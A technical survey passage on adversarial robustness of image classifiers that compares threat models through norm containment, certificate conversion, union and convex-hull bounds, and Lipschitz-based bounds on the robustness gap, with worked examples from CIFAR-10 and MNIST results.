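Containment is more helpful for checking whether a list of threat models is redundant. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method based on statistics of a network's weights, reports union accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ at 2/255, $\ell_2$ at 0.5 and $\ell_1$ at 12. The $\ell_2$ ball contains every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 2.3/255. A perfect $\ell_\infty$ attack at 2/255 therefore cannot break any image that withstands a perfect $\ell_2$ attack. The union reduces to the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ threat models. In the paper's other setting, with $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 and $\ell_2$ at 1.5, the $\ell_2$ ball contains every $\ell_\infty$ change only up to 6.9/255, so all three threat models can affect union accuracy.

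### Converting certificates from one norm to another

Going from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ works better than the reverse, because networks can withstand fairly large $\ell_2$ changes. Most practical uses involve randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input, lets the network classify each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, it must still win after any $\ell_2$ change up to a radius that one can compute from the vote. (The certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty, because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies.)

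An $\ell_2$ certificate covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget if its radius is at least $\sqrt{d}$ times that budget. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) used this conversion on CIFAR-10, where an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.435. When *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* appeared in 2021, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 by any method was 62.6%, achieved with smoothing.

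The conversion gets worse as the budget grows. A budget of 8/255 needs an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.739, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that the best certified accuracy smoothing had reached at this budget was 25.2%. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reached about 34.4% by training for $\ell_\infty$ certificates directly. At 16/255 the required radius is 3.48, and smoothing certifies only 10% of images, no more than a classifier that always predicts the same class. These figures come from different networks, so they compare methods rather than measure how much one network loses in the conversion.

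The loss arises because an $\ell_2$ certificate has to cover changes that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot make. The $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.739 touches the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 only at that ball's corners, where every colour value changes by the full 8/255. Elsewhere the $\ell_2$ ball extends much further and includes, for example, turning one colour value from 0 to 1.

A better choice of noise would not remove the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that if current smoothing techniques use only each class's share of the votes, they cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an $\ell_\infty$ radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The crude conversion therefore already has the best possible dependence on dimension for these certificates.

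The factor is also easy to forget when two budgets have the same numerical value. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that an $\ell_2$ certificate at 0.05 does not cover an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The required $\ell_2$ radius is 0.05 times the square root of the number of features that the budget covers. With 16 such features, the factor is 4 and the required radius is 0.2, compared with a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 images. The study still certifies a substantial share of its samples after the conversion.

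### The union of two threat models

Suppose somebody has measured a network's robust risk under $S$ and under $T$ separately, and now wants to know its risk under their union. For one input, let $a$ be the worst loss over $S(x)$ and $b$ the worst loss over $T(x)$. The worst loss over the union is

$$\max(a,b) = a + b - \min(a,b).$$

Both sets contain $x$ itself, so neither $a$ nor $b$ can be lower than the loss on the clean input. Replacing $\min(a,b)$ by the clean loss and averaging over inputs gives an upper bound. The lower bound holds because an attacker with both options can always use just one of them:

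$$\max(R_S, R_T) \;\le\; R_{S \cup T} \;\le\; R_S + R_T - R_0.$$

This argument works for any loss, including cross-entropy. Subtracting $R_S$ from the upper bound shows that adding $T$ to the threat model raises the risk by at most $R_T - R_0$, the increase that $T$ causes on its own.

Results from Dai and colleagues (2025) allow a check under 0-1 loss. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5 and then fine-tuned it on $\ell_2$ and StAdv attacks, using whichever raised the loss more on each image. The network's accuracy was 83.73% on clean images, 57.07% under $\ell_2$ and 58.67% under StAdv. In terms of accuracy, the bounds are

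$$57.07 + 58.67 - 83.73 = 32.01 \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; 57.07.$$

The measured union accuracy was 51.32%, about three quarters of the way from the lower end to the upper end. Together, the four figures determine what happened to every group of images:

| Outcome | Share of images (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 16.27 |
| Broken by both attacks | 19.31 |
| Broken only by $\ell_2$ | 7.35 |
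| Broken only by StAdv | 5.75 |
| Correct under both attacks | 51.32 |

The lower end of 32.01% would require the two attacks to succeed on entirely different images. If the attacks succeeded independently of each other on the correctly classified images, union accuracy would be $57.07 \times 58.67 / 83.73 \approx 40.0\%$. The actual union accuracy is 11 points higher because images vulnerable to one attack tend to be vulnerable to the other.

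Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same tendency in CIFAR-10 networks they trained against pairs of attacks. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks had an average accuracy of 64.1% and a union accuracy of 61.1%. Twice the difference, 6.0%, is the share of images on which exactly one of the attacks succeeded. For a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small rotations and shifts, the same calculation gives 13.4%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the type of perturbation.

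When the lower end is positive, as in the worked example, the width of the interval equals clean accuracy minus the higher of the two robust accuracies. The bounds are therefore narrow when at least one attack barely lowers accuracy. They are also narrow when one attack lowers accuracy to nearly zero. For example, before fine-tuning, a version of the network trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks had 69.7% accuracy under $\ell_2$ but 2.08% under StAdv, so its union accuracy must be between 0 and 2.08%.

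The upper bound on risk gets worse quickly with more attacks, because it adds the damage from each of them. After further fine-tuning on all four attacks that Dai and colleagues used, the network's accuracies were 66.21% ($\ell_2$), 57.53% (StAdv), 37.77% ($\ell_\infty$) and 69.32% (ReColor), with 83.64% on clean images. The lower bound on union accuracy is the sum of the four minus three times the clean accuracy, or −20%, which is uninformative. The upper bound is 37.77%, and the measured union accuracy was 36.02%. The $\ell_\infty$ attack broke nearly every image that any of the attacks broke, so the single worst attack predicts the union well for this network, but the geometry of the perturbation sets could not have shown this.

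### Exact conversion for linear classifiers

Containment has to allow for the worst possible shape of decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and its direction is known, the conversion between norms is exact. Let a two-class classifier predict by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Göpfert and colleagues give the distance from $x$ to its boundary in the three common norms, and Risse and colleagues prove the general version:

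$$r_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is called the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are duals of each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

If $w = (3, 4)$ and a point $x$ has score $w \cdot x + b = 7$, an attacker has to lower the score by 7 to reach the boundary.

| Norm | Dual norm of $w$ | Distance to the boundary | Cheapest change |
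|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 1 | $(-1, -1)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ | 1.4 | $(-0.84, -1.12)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | 1.75 | $(0, -1.75)$ |

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes both coordinates by the full budget, the $\ell_2$ attacker moves straight towards the boundary, and the $\ell_1$ attacker changes only the coordinate with the larger weight. The ratios between the three distances to the boundary don't depend on the point's score, so $R_\infty(\varepsilon) = R_2(1.4\,\varepsilon) = R_1(1.75\,\varepsilon)$ for every budget and every data distribution.

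For a general linear classifier with weights $w$, the factor from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$. It ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to $\sqrt{d}$, when all weights have the same magnitude. These are the two extremes of the containment bounds, so the bounds cannot be improved even for linear classifiers without some information about the weights.

Because each classifier has its own factor, two classifiers may rank differently in different norms. Suppose that every data point lies at $\ell_2$ distance 1.2 from the boundary of a classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ and 1.4 from the boundary of one with weights $(3, 4)$. The second classifier is more robust in $\ell_2$, but the $\ell_\infty$ distances are 1.2 and 1.0, so the first is more robust in $\ell_\infty$. Risse and colleagues found such a reversal between two CIFAR-10 networks. The one trained for $\ell_2$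 robustness did better at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, and the one trained for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ robustness did better at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1.

The single factor also applies only when there are two classes. With ten classes, each pair has its own flat boundary and its own factor, and the class nearest in one norm may not be nearest in another.

### Why curved boundaries break the conversion

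Along a curved boundary the direction changes from place to place, and the factor changes with it. The earlier parabola example from Göpfert and colleagues makes this easy to calculate. Their classifier predicts by the sign of $x_1^2 - x_2$, so its boundary is the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$. Consider two points below the curve, both at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from it:

- $A = (0, -1)$ lies directly under the lowest point of the parabola, where the boundary is horizontal. The cheapest change in every norm is to move straight up by 1, so all three distances are 1.
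- $B \approx (1.21, -0.46)$ is closest to the boundary at $(0.5, 0.25)$, where the curve rises at 45 degrees. The cheapest $\ell_2$ change moves both coordinates by 0.71. Its $\ell_\infty$ length is 0.71 and its $\ell_1$ length is 1.41, and no shorter change exists in either norm.

The factor from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ is 1 at $A$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ at $B$. Containment permits factors from 1 to $\sqrt{d}$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ in two dimensions, so this one classifier reaches both ends of the range.

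A dataset made up only of copies of $A$ and one split equally between $A$ and $B$ have the same $\ell_2$ curve, with risk 0 below a budget of 1 and risk 1 from there on. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.8, however, the risk is 0 on the first dataset and 0.5 on the second. On a real network the factor can vary between 1 and 55 from image to image, and the robustness curve does not determine it.

### A certificate for every norm from two

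The flat-boundary argument becomes useful again when a classifier is robust in two norms. Croce and Hein (2019) asked what robustness in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ implies for the norms in between.

Take the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 12 for $\ell_1$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. If nothing is known about the classifier except that it is right throughout both balls, the attacker has to leave their union. A change outside the union must alter at least one number by more than 8/255, and its absolute changes must add up to more than 12. The shortest way to satisfy both conditions in $\ell_2$ is to change one number by 8/255 and spread the rest evenly over the others. For $\ell_1$ budget $\varepsilon_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon_\infty$, this gives an $\ell_2$ radius of

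$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.218.$$

Containment in the $\ell_1$ ball alone already guarantees 0.217, so knowing about the $\ell_\infty$ ball as well adds almost nothing.

For a linear classifier, the guarantee covers a much larger set, the convex hull of the two balls. The hull consists of every mixture $\beta\delta_1 + (1-\beta)\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ is in the $\ell_1$ ball, $\delta_2$ is in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A linear score under the mixture lies between the scores under $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, so if neither of those changes crosses the decision boundary, the mixture cannot cross it either.

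To find the largest $\ell_2$ ball inside the hull, one can look for the linear classifier that is least robust in $\ell_2$ while still meeting both budgets. Suppose it gives equal weight to $k$ of the 3,072 numbers and ignores the rest, and its boundary lies at $\ell_1$ distance 12. By the formula for linear classifiers, its $\ell_\infty$ distance is $12/k$ and its $\ell_2$ distance is $12/\sqrt{k}$. A larger $k$ lowers the $\ell_2$ distance, but the $\ell_\infty$ distance must stay at or above 8/255, so $k$ can be at most 382.5. The worst case therefore puts full weight on 382 numbers and half weight on one more. Croce and Hein's exact formula for $\ell_2$ expresses this as

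$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5 - 0.5 + 0.25}} \approx 0.614,$$

where $\alpha = 0.5$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = 382.5$. Croce and Hein (2022) print 0.6178 for the same budgets, which appears to be a slip in the arithmetic. It does not affect their argument, since either value exceeds the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

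The hull radius is 2.8 times the union radius. It is close to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$ and does not depend on the dimension, whereas the union radius shrinks as $d$ grows. For CIFAR-10, the ratio of the hull radius to the union radius can reach about 5.3, when $\varepsilon_1$ is $\sqrt{d}$ times $\varepsilon_\infty$.

### Why the network must be affine around the input

A curved decision boundary can enter the convex hull without touching either ball. The smallest perturbation outside the union, measured in $\ell_2$, changes one input value by slightly more than 8/255 and the others by about 1/255 each, and it lies well inside the hull. A nonlinear classifier could misclassify a small region around that point and still be correct everywhere in the two balls. For such a classifier, certificates for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ imply no robustness beyond an $\ell_2$ radius of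 0.218.

Croce and Hein (2019) get around this by using the structure of ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within each region the logits are affine functions of the input (linear plus a constant), so the decision boundaries there are flat. The certificate then takes four steps:

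1. Find the region that contains the input $x$.
2. Compute the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances from $x$ to every side of the region and to every decision boundary of the affine function inside it.
3. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ be the smallest distances in each norm.
4. Put $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ in place of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ in the hull formula.

None of these flat surfaces cuts the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\rho_1$ or the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\rho_\infty$, so none cuts their hull. The network is therefore affine throughout the hull, and its prediction is constant there. The same argument, with the formula suitably adjusted, covers every $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ between 1 and infinity.

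The certificate depends on the distance from $x$ to the sides of the region as well as to the decision boundaries. If a side passes very close to $x$, the certificate is tiny, even if the prediction stays the same far beyond that side. Ordinary networks have many such sides near each image, so Croce and Hein add a training penalty that pushes both the sides and the decision boundaries away from the training images in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$.

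### Certified in one norm, unproven in another

Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that a robustness certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. They used budgets of 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.3 for $\ell_2$, and computed the errors on the first 1,000 test images.

| Training method | $\ell_\infty$ error under attack (%) | $\ell_\infty$ certified error (%) | $\ell_2$ error under attack (%) | $\ell_2$ certified error (%) |
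|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's method, $\ell_\infty$ | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 100 |
| Margin regularisation, $\ell_\infty$ | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Margin regularisation for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 12.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 10.4 |

For the three networks trained only for $\ell_\infty$, attacks and certificates determine the $\ell_\infty$ risk exactly. Under $\ell_2$, the attacks found few errors, but the verifier could not certify any image. The corresponding $\ell_2$ certified errors were also above 99% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For the network in the first row, the interval from the section on measurement only places the gap from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ between −1.6 and +95.6 points.

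The true gap is probably near the lower end. On an undefended MNIST network, every adversarial perturbation that Croce and Hein's $\ell_2$ attack found had an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 0.1, so all of them lay inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, even though the $\ell_2$ ball extends beyond it. A network that resists all $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1 would block attacks like these. However, this evidence comes from one attack on a different network, so it does not prove that the gap is near the lower end.

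Geometry explains only part of the failure to certify. Containment extends the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee to an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, a third of what was needed. On German traffic signs the $\ell_2$ budget was almost 13 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget, so containment covered an even smaller fraction of it. Yet for the network trained with margin regularisation for $\ell_\infty$, direct $\ell_2$ verification bounded the risk between 40.9% and 41.7%. On CIFAR-10, with the same ratio of budgets, the $\ell_2$ certified errors of the three $\ell_\infty$-trained networks ranged from 66.1% to 84.7%.

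For $\ell_\infty$, Croce and Hein could use an exact verifier based on integer programming. It was too slow for $\ell_2$, so they had to rely on a looser one, whose success depends on how many of the network's units might switch on or off within the ball.

Training for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ reduced the $\ell_2$ certified error on MNIST to 10.4%, although the training penalty contained no $\ell_2$ term. The hull argument predicts this kind of benefit, since the $\ell_1$ budget of 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 give a hull radius of 0.316, just above the $\ell_2$ budget. The 10.4% comes from a direct $\ell_2$ verifier, not from the hull formula. The certificates came with a higher clean error, 3.0% compared with 1.2% to 1.7% for the networks trained only for $\ell_\infty$.

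### The hull as a rule of thumb for deep networks

Large networks are not affine over balls of the usual size, so the hull certificate does not apply to them. Croce and Hein (2022) conjectured that its prediction would still hold approximately. They fine-tuned networks on only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, choosing one of the two for each batch, and then measured $\ell_2$ robustness. For the ResNet-18 from the containment example, three epochs of fine-tuning raised robust accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 from 59.8% to 68.1%.

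In a separate experiment, Croce and Hein tested whether the hull or the union better predicts $\ell_2$ robustness. They fine-tuned the same ResNet-18 with different pairs of budgets whose product was fixed, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The hull radius stays near 0.61 across these pairs, while the union radius more than triples, from 0.13 to over 0.4. The resulting networks had similar $\ell_2$ robustness curves, whereas they should have differed widely if robustness depended on the union. Croce and Hein attribute the small differences to clean accuracy. The similarity favours the hull, but some of it may come from the shared starting network, which already had considerable $\ell_2$ robustness before fine-tuning.

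Tramèr and Boneh had earlier tested the hull more directly by attacking it. Their attacker can split its budget between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, and the changes it can make are exactly the convex hull of the two balls. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against both, accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker chose one kind of noise for each image and 58.0% when it could mix the two. If the network were affine around every image, the two figures would be equal. The loss of 3.1 points is small, although a stronger attack on the hull might find more errors.

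This analysis does not cover spatial changes, because how a rotation alters pixel values depends on the image. When Tramèr and Boneh combined $\ell_\infty$ noise with small rotations and shifts, the corresponding accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

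## Bounds from how far an attack moves the network's outputs

Geometric bounds hold for every classifier, so they cannot distinguish a network that an attack does not affect from one that fails under it. Two papers instead measure how far an attack moves the network's outputs, then use the Lipschitz property of the loss to turn that distance into three upper bounds on the gap in loss between threat models. Applying these bounds to accuracy takes an extra step.

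Split the network into two parts, $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns a picture into a list of features and $g$ turns the features into logits. In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues (2022) let $h$ be the whole network, so that the features are the logits and $g$ does nothing. They measure how far apart two outputs for the same picture can get, and call the average over pictures the variation:

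$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\,\max_{u,\,v\,\in\, N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2.$$

Dai and colleagues (2025) instead measure the distance from the clean output, which gives the displacement:

$$\mathcal{D}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in N(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2.$$

Variation is the average diameter of the set of reachable outputs. Displacement, which Dai and colleagues call the radius in their conference slides, is that set's average radius around the clean output. By the triangle inequality, $\mathcal{D} \le \mathcal{V} \le 2\mathcal{D}$. Both can be estimated from unlabelled images because neither depends on the true class.

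A small example shows where each bound is loose. Suppose the network has a single logit, $h(x)=x$, and the loss rises by 1 whenever the logit rises by 1. The source attacker can change $x$ by up to 1, and the target attacker by up to 1.5. The worst points are $x+1$ and $x+1.5$, so the true gap is 0.5.

### The variation bound

Suppose $S(x) \subseteq T(x)$ for every input, the loss is Lipschitz in the logits with constant $L$, and $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $\sigma$. Theorem 4.2 of Dai and colleagues (2022) then amounts to

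$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\;\le\;L\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

The proof works on one input at a time. Write $\ell(x')$ for the loss at $x'$.

1. Replace the difference of two maxima by the largest difference between any target point and any source point: $\max_{T}\ell-\max_{S}\ell \le \max_{u\in T,\,v\in S}[\ell(u)-\ell(v)]$. In the example, the value jumps from 0.5 to 2.5.
2. Bound the difference in loss by $L$ times the distance between the logits. The example stays at 2.5, because its loss has slope 1 everywhere.
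3. Bound the distance between the logits by $\sigma$ times the distance between the features. The example again stays at 2.5.
4. Let $v$ range over $T$ instead of $S$. The value rises to 3.

Most of the slack comes from step 1. The left side subtracts the highest loss the source attacker can cause, while the right side subtracts the lowest loss anywhere in the source set. This step's slack therefore equals the spread of the loss over $S(x)$, which is 2 in the example. Step 4 then removes the source from the formula, so if the source radius were also 1.5, the bound would still be 3 even though the true gap would be 0.

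Step 3 leaves the bound unchanged when $h$ already outputs the logits. Otherwise, it can only make the bound larger, so tracking logits is better than tracking features when the complete network is available.

### The Hausdorff bound

In the appendix of the same paper, Theorem B.2 avoids the costly first step. It uses the directed Hausdorff distance,

$$H(T(x),S(x))=\max_{u\,\in\, T(x)}\;\min_{v\,\in\, S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2,$$

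which is the distance from the most remote target output to the nearest source output. The proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite the difference of maxima as $\max_{u\in T}\min_{v\in S}[\ell(u)-\ell(v)]$. This is an equality, because subtracting the highest source loss is the same as choosing the source point that makes the difference smallest.
2. Apply the Lipschitz property of the loss.
3. Apply the Lipschitz property of $g$.

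The result is $R_T-R_S\le L\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,H(T(x),S(x))$. In the example it gives 0.5, the true gap. It is zero when source and target coincide.

Dai and colleagues (2022) state the theorem for targets that contain the source, but no step of the proof needs this. The bound therefore also covers sets that merely overlap, such as $\ell_2$ noise and StAdv. Exchanging the two threat models gives a lower bound as well:

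$$-L\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,H(S(x),T(x))\;\le\;R_T-R_S\;\le\;L\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,H(T(x),S(x)).$$

When the source lies inside the target, the left side is zero, which repeats what already follows from containment. When the target lies inside the source, the right side is zero.

The remaining slack comes from the Lipschitz steps, which treat every movement of the outputs as if it raised the loss. Suppose the target attacker in the example could lower $x$ by up to 1.5 but raise it only by 1. The extra room to lower $x$ never raises the loss, so the gap is 0, but the Hausdorff bound is still 0.5.

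### The sum of two displacements

Theorem 3.1 of Dai and colleagues (2025) doesn't assume containment. Apart from a sampling term, to which we return below, it reads

$$R_T-R_S\;\le\;L\,\big(\mathcal{D}(h,T)+\mathcal{D}(h,S)\big),$$

where $h$ now outputs the logits and $T$ is whichever of the two attacks has the higher risk. The proof begins with $x_T$ and $x_S$, the points where each attacker causes the highest loss.

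1. Bound the difference in loss by $L\,\|h(x_T)-h(x_S)\|_2$. The example gives 0.5, still exact.
2. Insert the clean output and use the triangle inequality: $\|h(x_T)-h(x_S)\|_2\le\|h(x_T)-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x_S)-h(x)\|_2$. The value jumps to $1.5+1=2.5$.
3. Replace $x_T$ and $x_S$ by the points that move the logits furthest. The example stays at 2.5, but on a real network the furthest point need not be the most harmful one.

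The triangle inequality is exact only if the two attacks push the logits in opposite directions. Attacks that both aim at misclassification will often push them in similar directions. The two displacements should then largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other, but the bound adds their sizes. Step 1 also loosens the bound when neither set contains the other, because it bounds the absolute difference for each input. Inputs on which the source attack does more harm therefore increase the bound, even though they reduce the gap.

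The next table varies the example. The last column contains the displacement under the target alone.

| Source changes to $x$ | Target changes to $x$ | True gap | Variation | Hausdorff | Sum of displacements | Target displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| none | −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
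| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The variation bound is tighter than the sum bound in the fourth row but looser in the first, so neither is always tighter. The Hausdorff bound is never looser than either.

The last column is also a valid bound, and it is never worse than variation or the sum. Because the source set contains $x$, the source risk is at least the clean risk $R_0$, and so

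$$R_T-R_S\;\le\;R_T-R_0\;\le\;L\,\mathcal{D}(h,T).$$

The source displacement in Theorem 3.1 is therefore unnecessary. If nobody knows which attack is harder, the larger of the two displacements bounds the gap in either direction, so they need not be added. The same inequality shows that the variation bound holds without containment.

Dai and colleagues (2025) take the theorem as a reason to keep displacement small under whatever attack is known during training. But if the new attack is harder, reducing this source displacement lowers the tighter bound only if the target displacement falls too. That link needs separate evidence, which an expansion function is meant to supply.

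A corollary in the same paper bounds the rise from the clean loss to the loss under the union of both attacks, again by the sum of the displacements. Its proof first derives a tighter bound, the average over inputs of the larger of the two displacements, and then loosens it to the sum. In the first row of the table, the tighter bound is 1.5, which is exact, while the sum is 2.5.

Dai and colleagues (2025) compared the two sides of this corollary while fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network. The network had been trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and for 25 epochs they also trained it against StAdv. The rise in loss and the total displacement were correlated, and both grew during fine-tuning, with or without a penalty on displacement. The penalty kept both lower. This supports using displacement as a signal of the gap, but a correlation doesn't measure how tight the bound is.

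### How tight the original result was

The 2025 theorem adapts a result about pretraining from *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022). Developers often freeze a network trained on a large dataset and train only a new final layer for their own task. Nern and colleagues asked how much robustness the new classifier can lose through the frozen features. Their classifier is $f(x)=W h(x)$, where $h$ is the frozen network and $W$ is the matrix of the final layer. The source is the clean image.

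For cross-entropy they proved that the loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit. Each logit is the product of one row $W_i$ of the matrix with the features, so it moves by at most $\|W_i\|_2$ times the movement of the features. Together, on any fixed set of pictures,

$$\text{rise in cross-entropy}\;\le\;2\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2\;\times\;\text{average largest movement of the features}.$$

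Nern and colleagues call the last factor the adversarial sensitivity score. The result is useful mainly because this score depends only on the features and the attack, so it is fixed before anyone chooses a task.

The paper tests the bound on two adversarially trained networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and attacked at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, the other on ImageNet and attacked at 1/255. It divides both sides of the bound by $2\max_i\|W_i\|_2$, which gives 0.08 and 0.98 for the first row below. Multiplying by the same factor gives the figures in units of loss.

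| Pretraining | New task | Measured rise in loss | Bound | Bound ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 19.4 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (natural scenes) | 0.47 | 6.5 | 14 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.40 | 213 | 23 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 7.7 | 55 |

The bound is 12 to 55 times too large. A classifier that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 on the rise excludes almost nothing of interest. Still, sorting the six rows by the bound gives the same order as sorting them by the measured rise, except that the two smallest values change places. Six rows are weak evidence, but they suggest that the bound can warn of a large loss of robustness even though it cannot predict how large the loss will be.

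A penalty on the weights of the final layer tightened the bound somewhat. For the first row, it reduced the largest row length from 4.4 to 2.1 and the bound from 8.6 to 4.1. The measured rise also fell, from 0.74 to 0.46, so the bound was still about nine times the measured rise.

The team also ran regression experiments, in which the network predicted a property such as the position or size of a simple shape. The loss was the distance between the prediction and the true value, which has slope 1, so a varying slope can't explain much of the slack. The bound exceeded the measured rise by a factor of 7 to 20 for untrained and normally trained networks, and by a factor of 23 to about 150 for adversarially trained ones. This is probably because the final layer computes a single number from 84 features, so it depends on only one direction among them, and the bound assumes that the attack moves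 the features exactly in that direction. The results suggest that this assumption is especially far off for robust networks, which are the ones people most want to make claims about.

### What the loss has to satisfy

All three bounds require a Lipschitz loss. Cross-entropy in terms of the logits $z$ is $-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its gradient is $p-e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives the Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$ from the fact that two probability vectors are at most $\sqrt2$ apart.

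The gradient comes close to this length only when the network is almost certain of one wrong class. In general, its length is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$. When the true class has probability 0.9, this limit is about 0.14, a tenth of the constant in the bound. If a network stays confident and correct throughout the perturbation set, its loss therefore changes far less than the bound allows.

The bound is also loose because it counts logit movements that don't affect the loss. Adding 1 to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, but it moves the logits by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, so the bound allows the loss to change by 4.5. This slack is easy to remove by subtracting the average logit from each logit before measuring distances. The bounds remain valid because cross-entropy does not depend on the average logit.

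Theorem 3.1 also requires an upper limit $B$ on the loss, but only the sampling term uses it, so the variation and Hausdorff bounds don't need it. Cross-entropy has no limit that holds for every network, but a fixed network's logits are bounded on images with values between 0 and 1, so its loss is too. Finding that limit would take a verifier. For instance, if a wrong class's logit can exceed the true class's by at most 30, the loss on ten classes is at most $30+\ln 10\approx32.3$. It is simpler to cap the loss at a chosen value, which keeps it Lipschitz with the same constant.

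### From loss to accuracy

Displacement alone cannot bound accuracy, because the 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz. For example, a two-class network might output a logit of 0.01 for the true class and 0 for the other on every picture. An attack that swaps them moves the logits by only 0.014 and raises cross-entropy by 0.01, but it reduces accuracy from 100% to zero.

What matters is how the displacement compares with the margin, the lead of the true class over its strongest rival:

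$$m(z,y)=z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j.$$

The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The ramp loss, in the form that *WAT* (2023) gives, replaces the jump at zero by a slope of width $\gamma$:

$$\phi_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m\le 0\\ 1-m/\gamma & 0<m<\gamma\\ 0 & m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1 and is never below the 0-1 loss. It is Lipschitz in the margin with constant $1/\gamma$, as *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) notes. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) proves that the margin changes by at most twice the distance between the logits, in any $\ell_p$ norm. The ramp loss is therefore Lipschitz in the logits with constant $2/\gamma$, which *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) uses.

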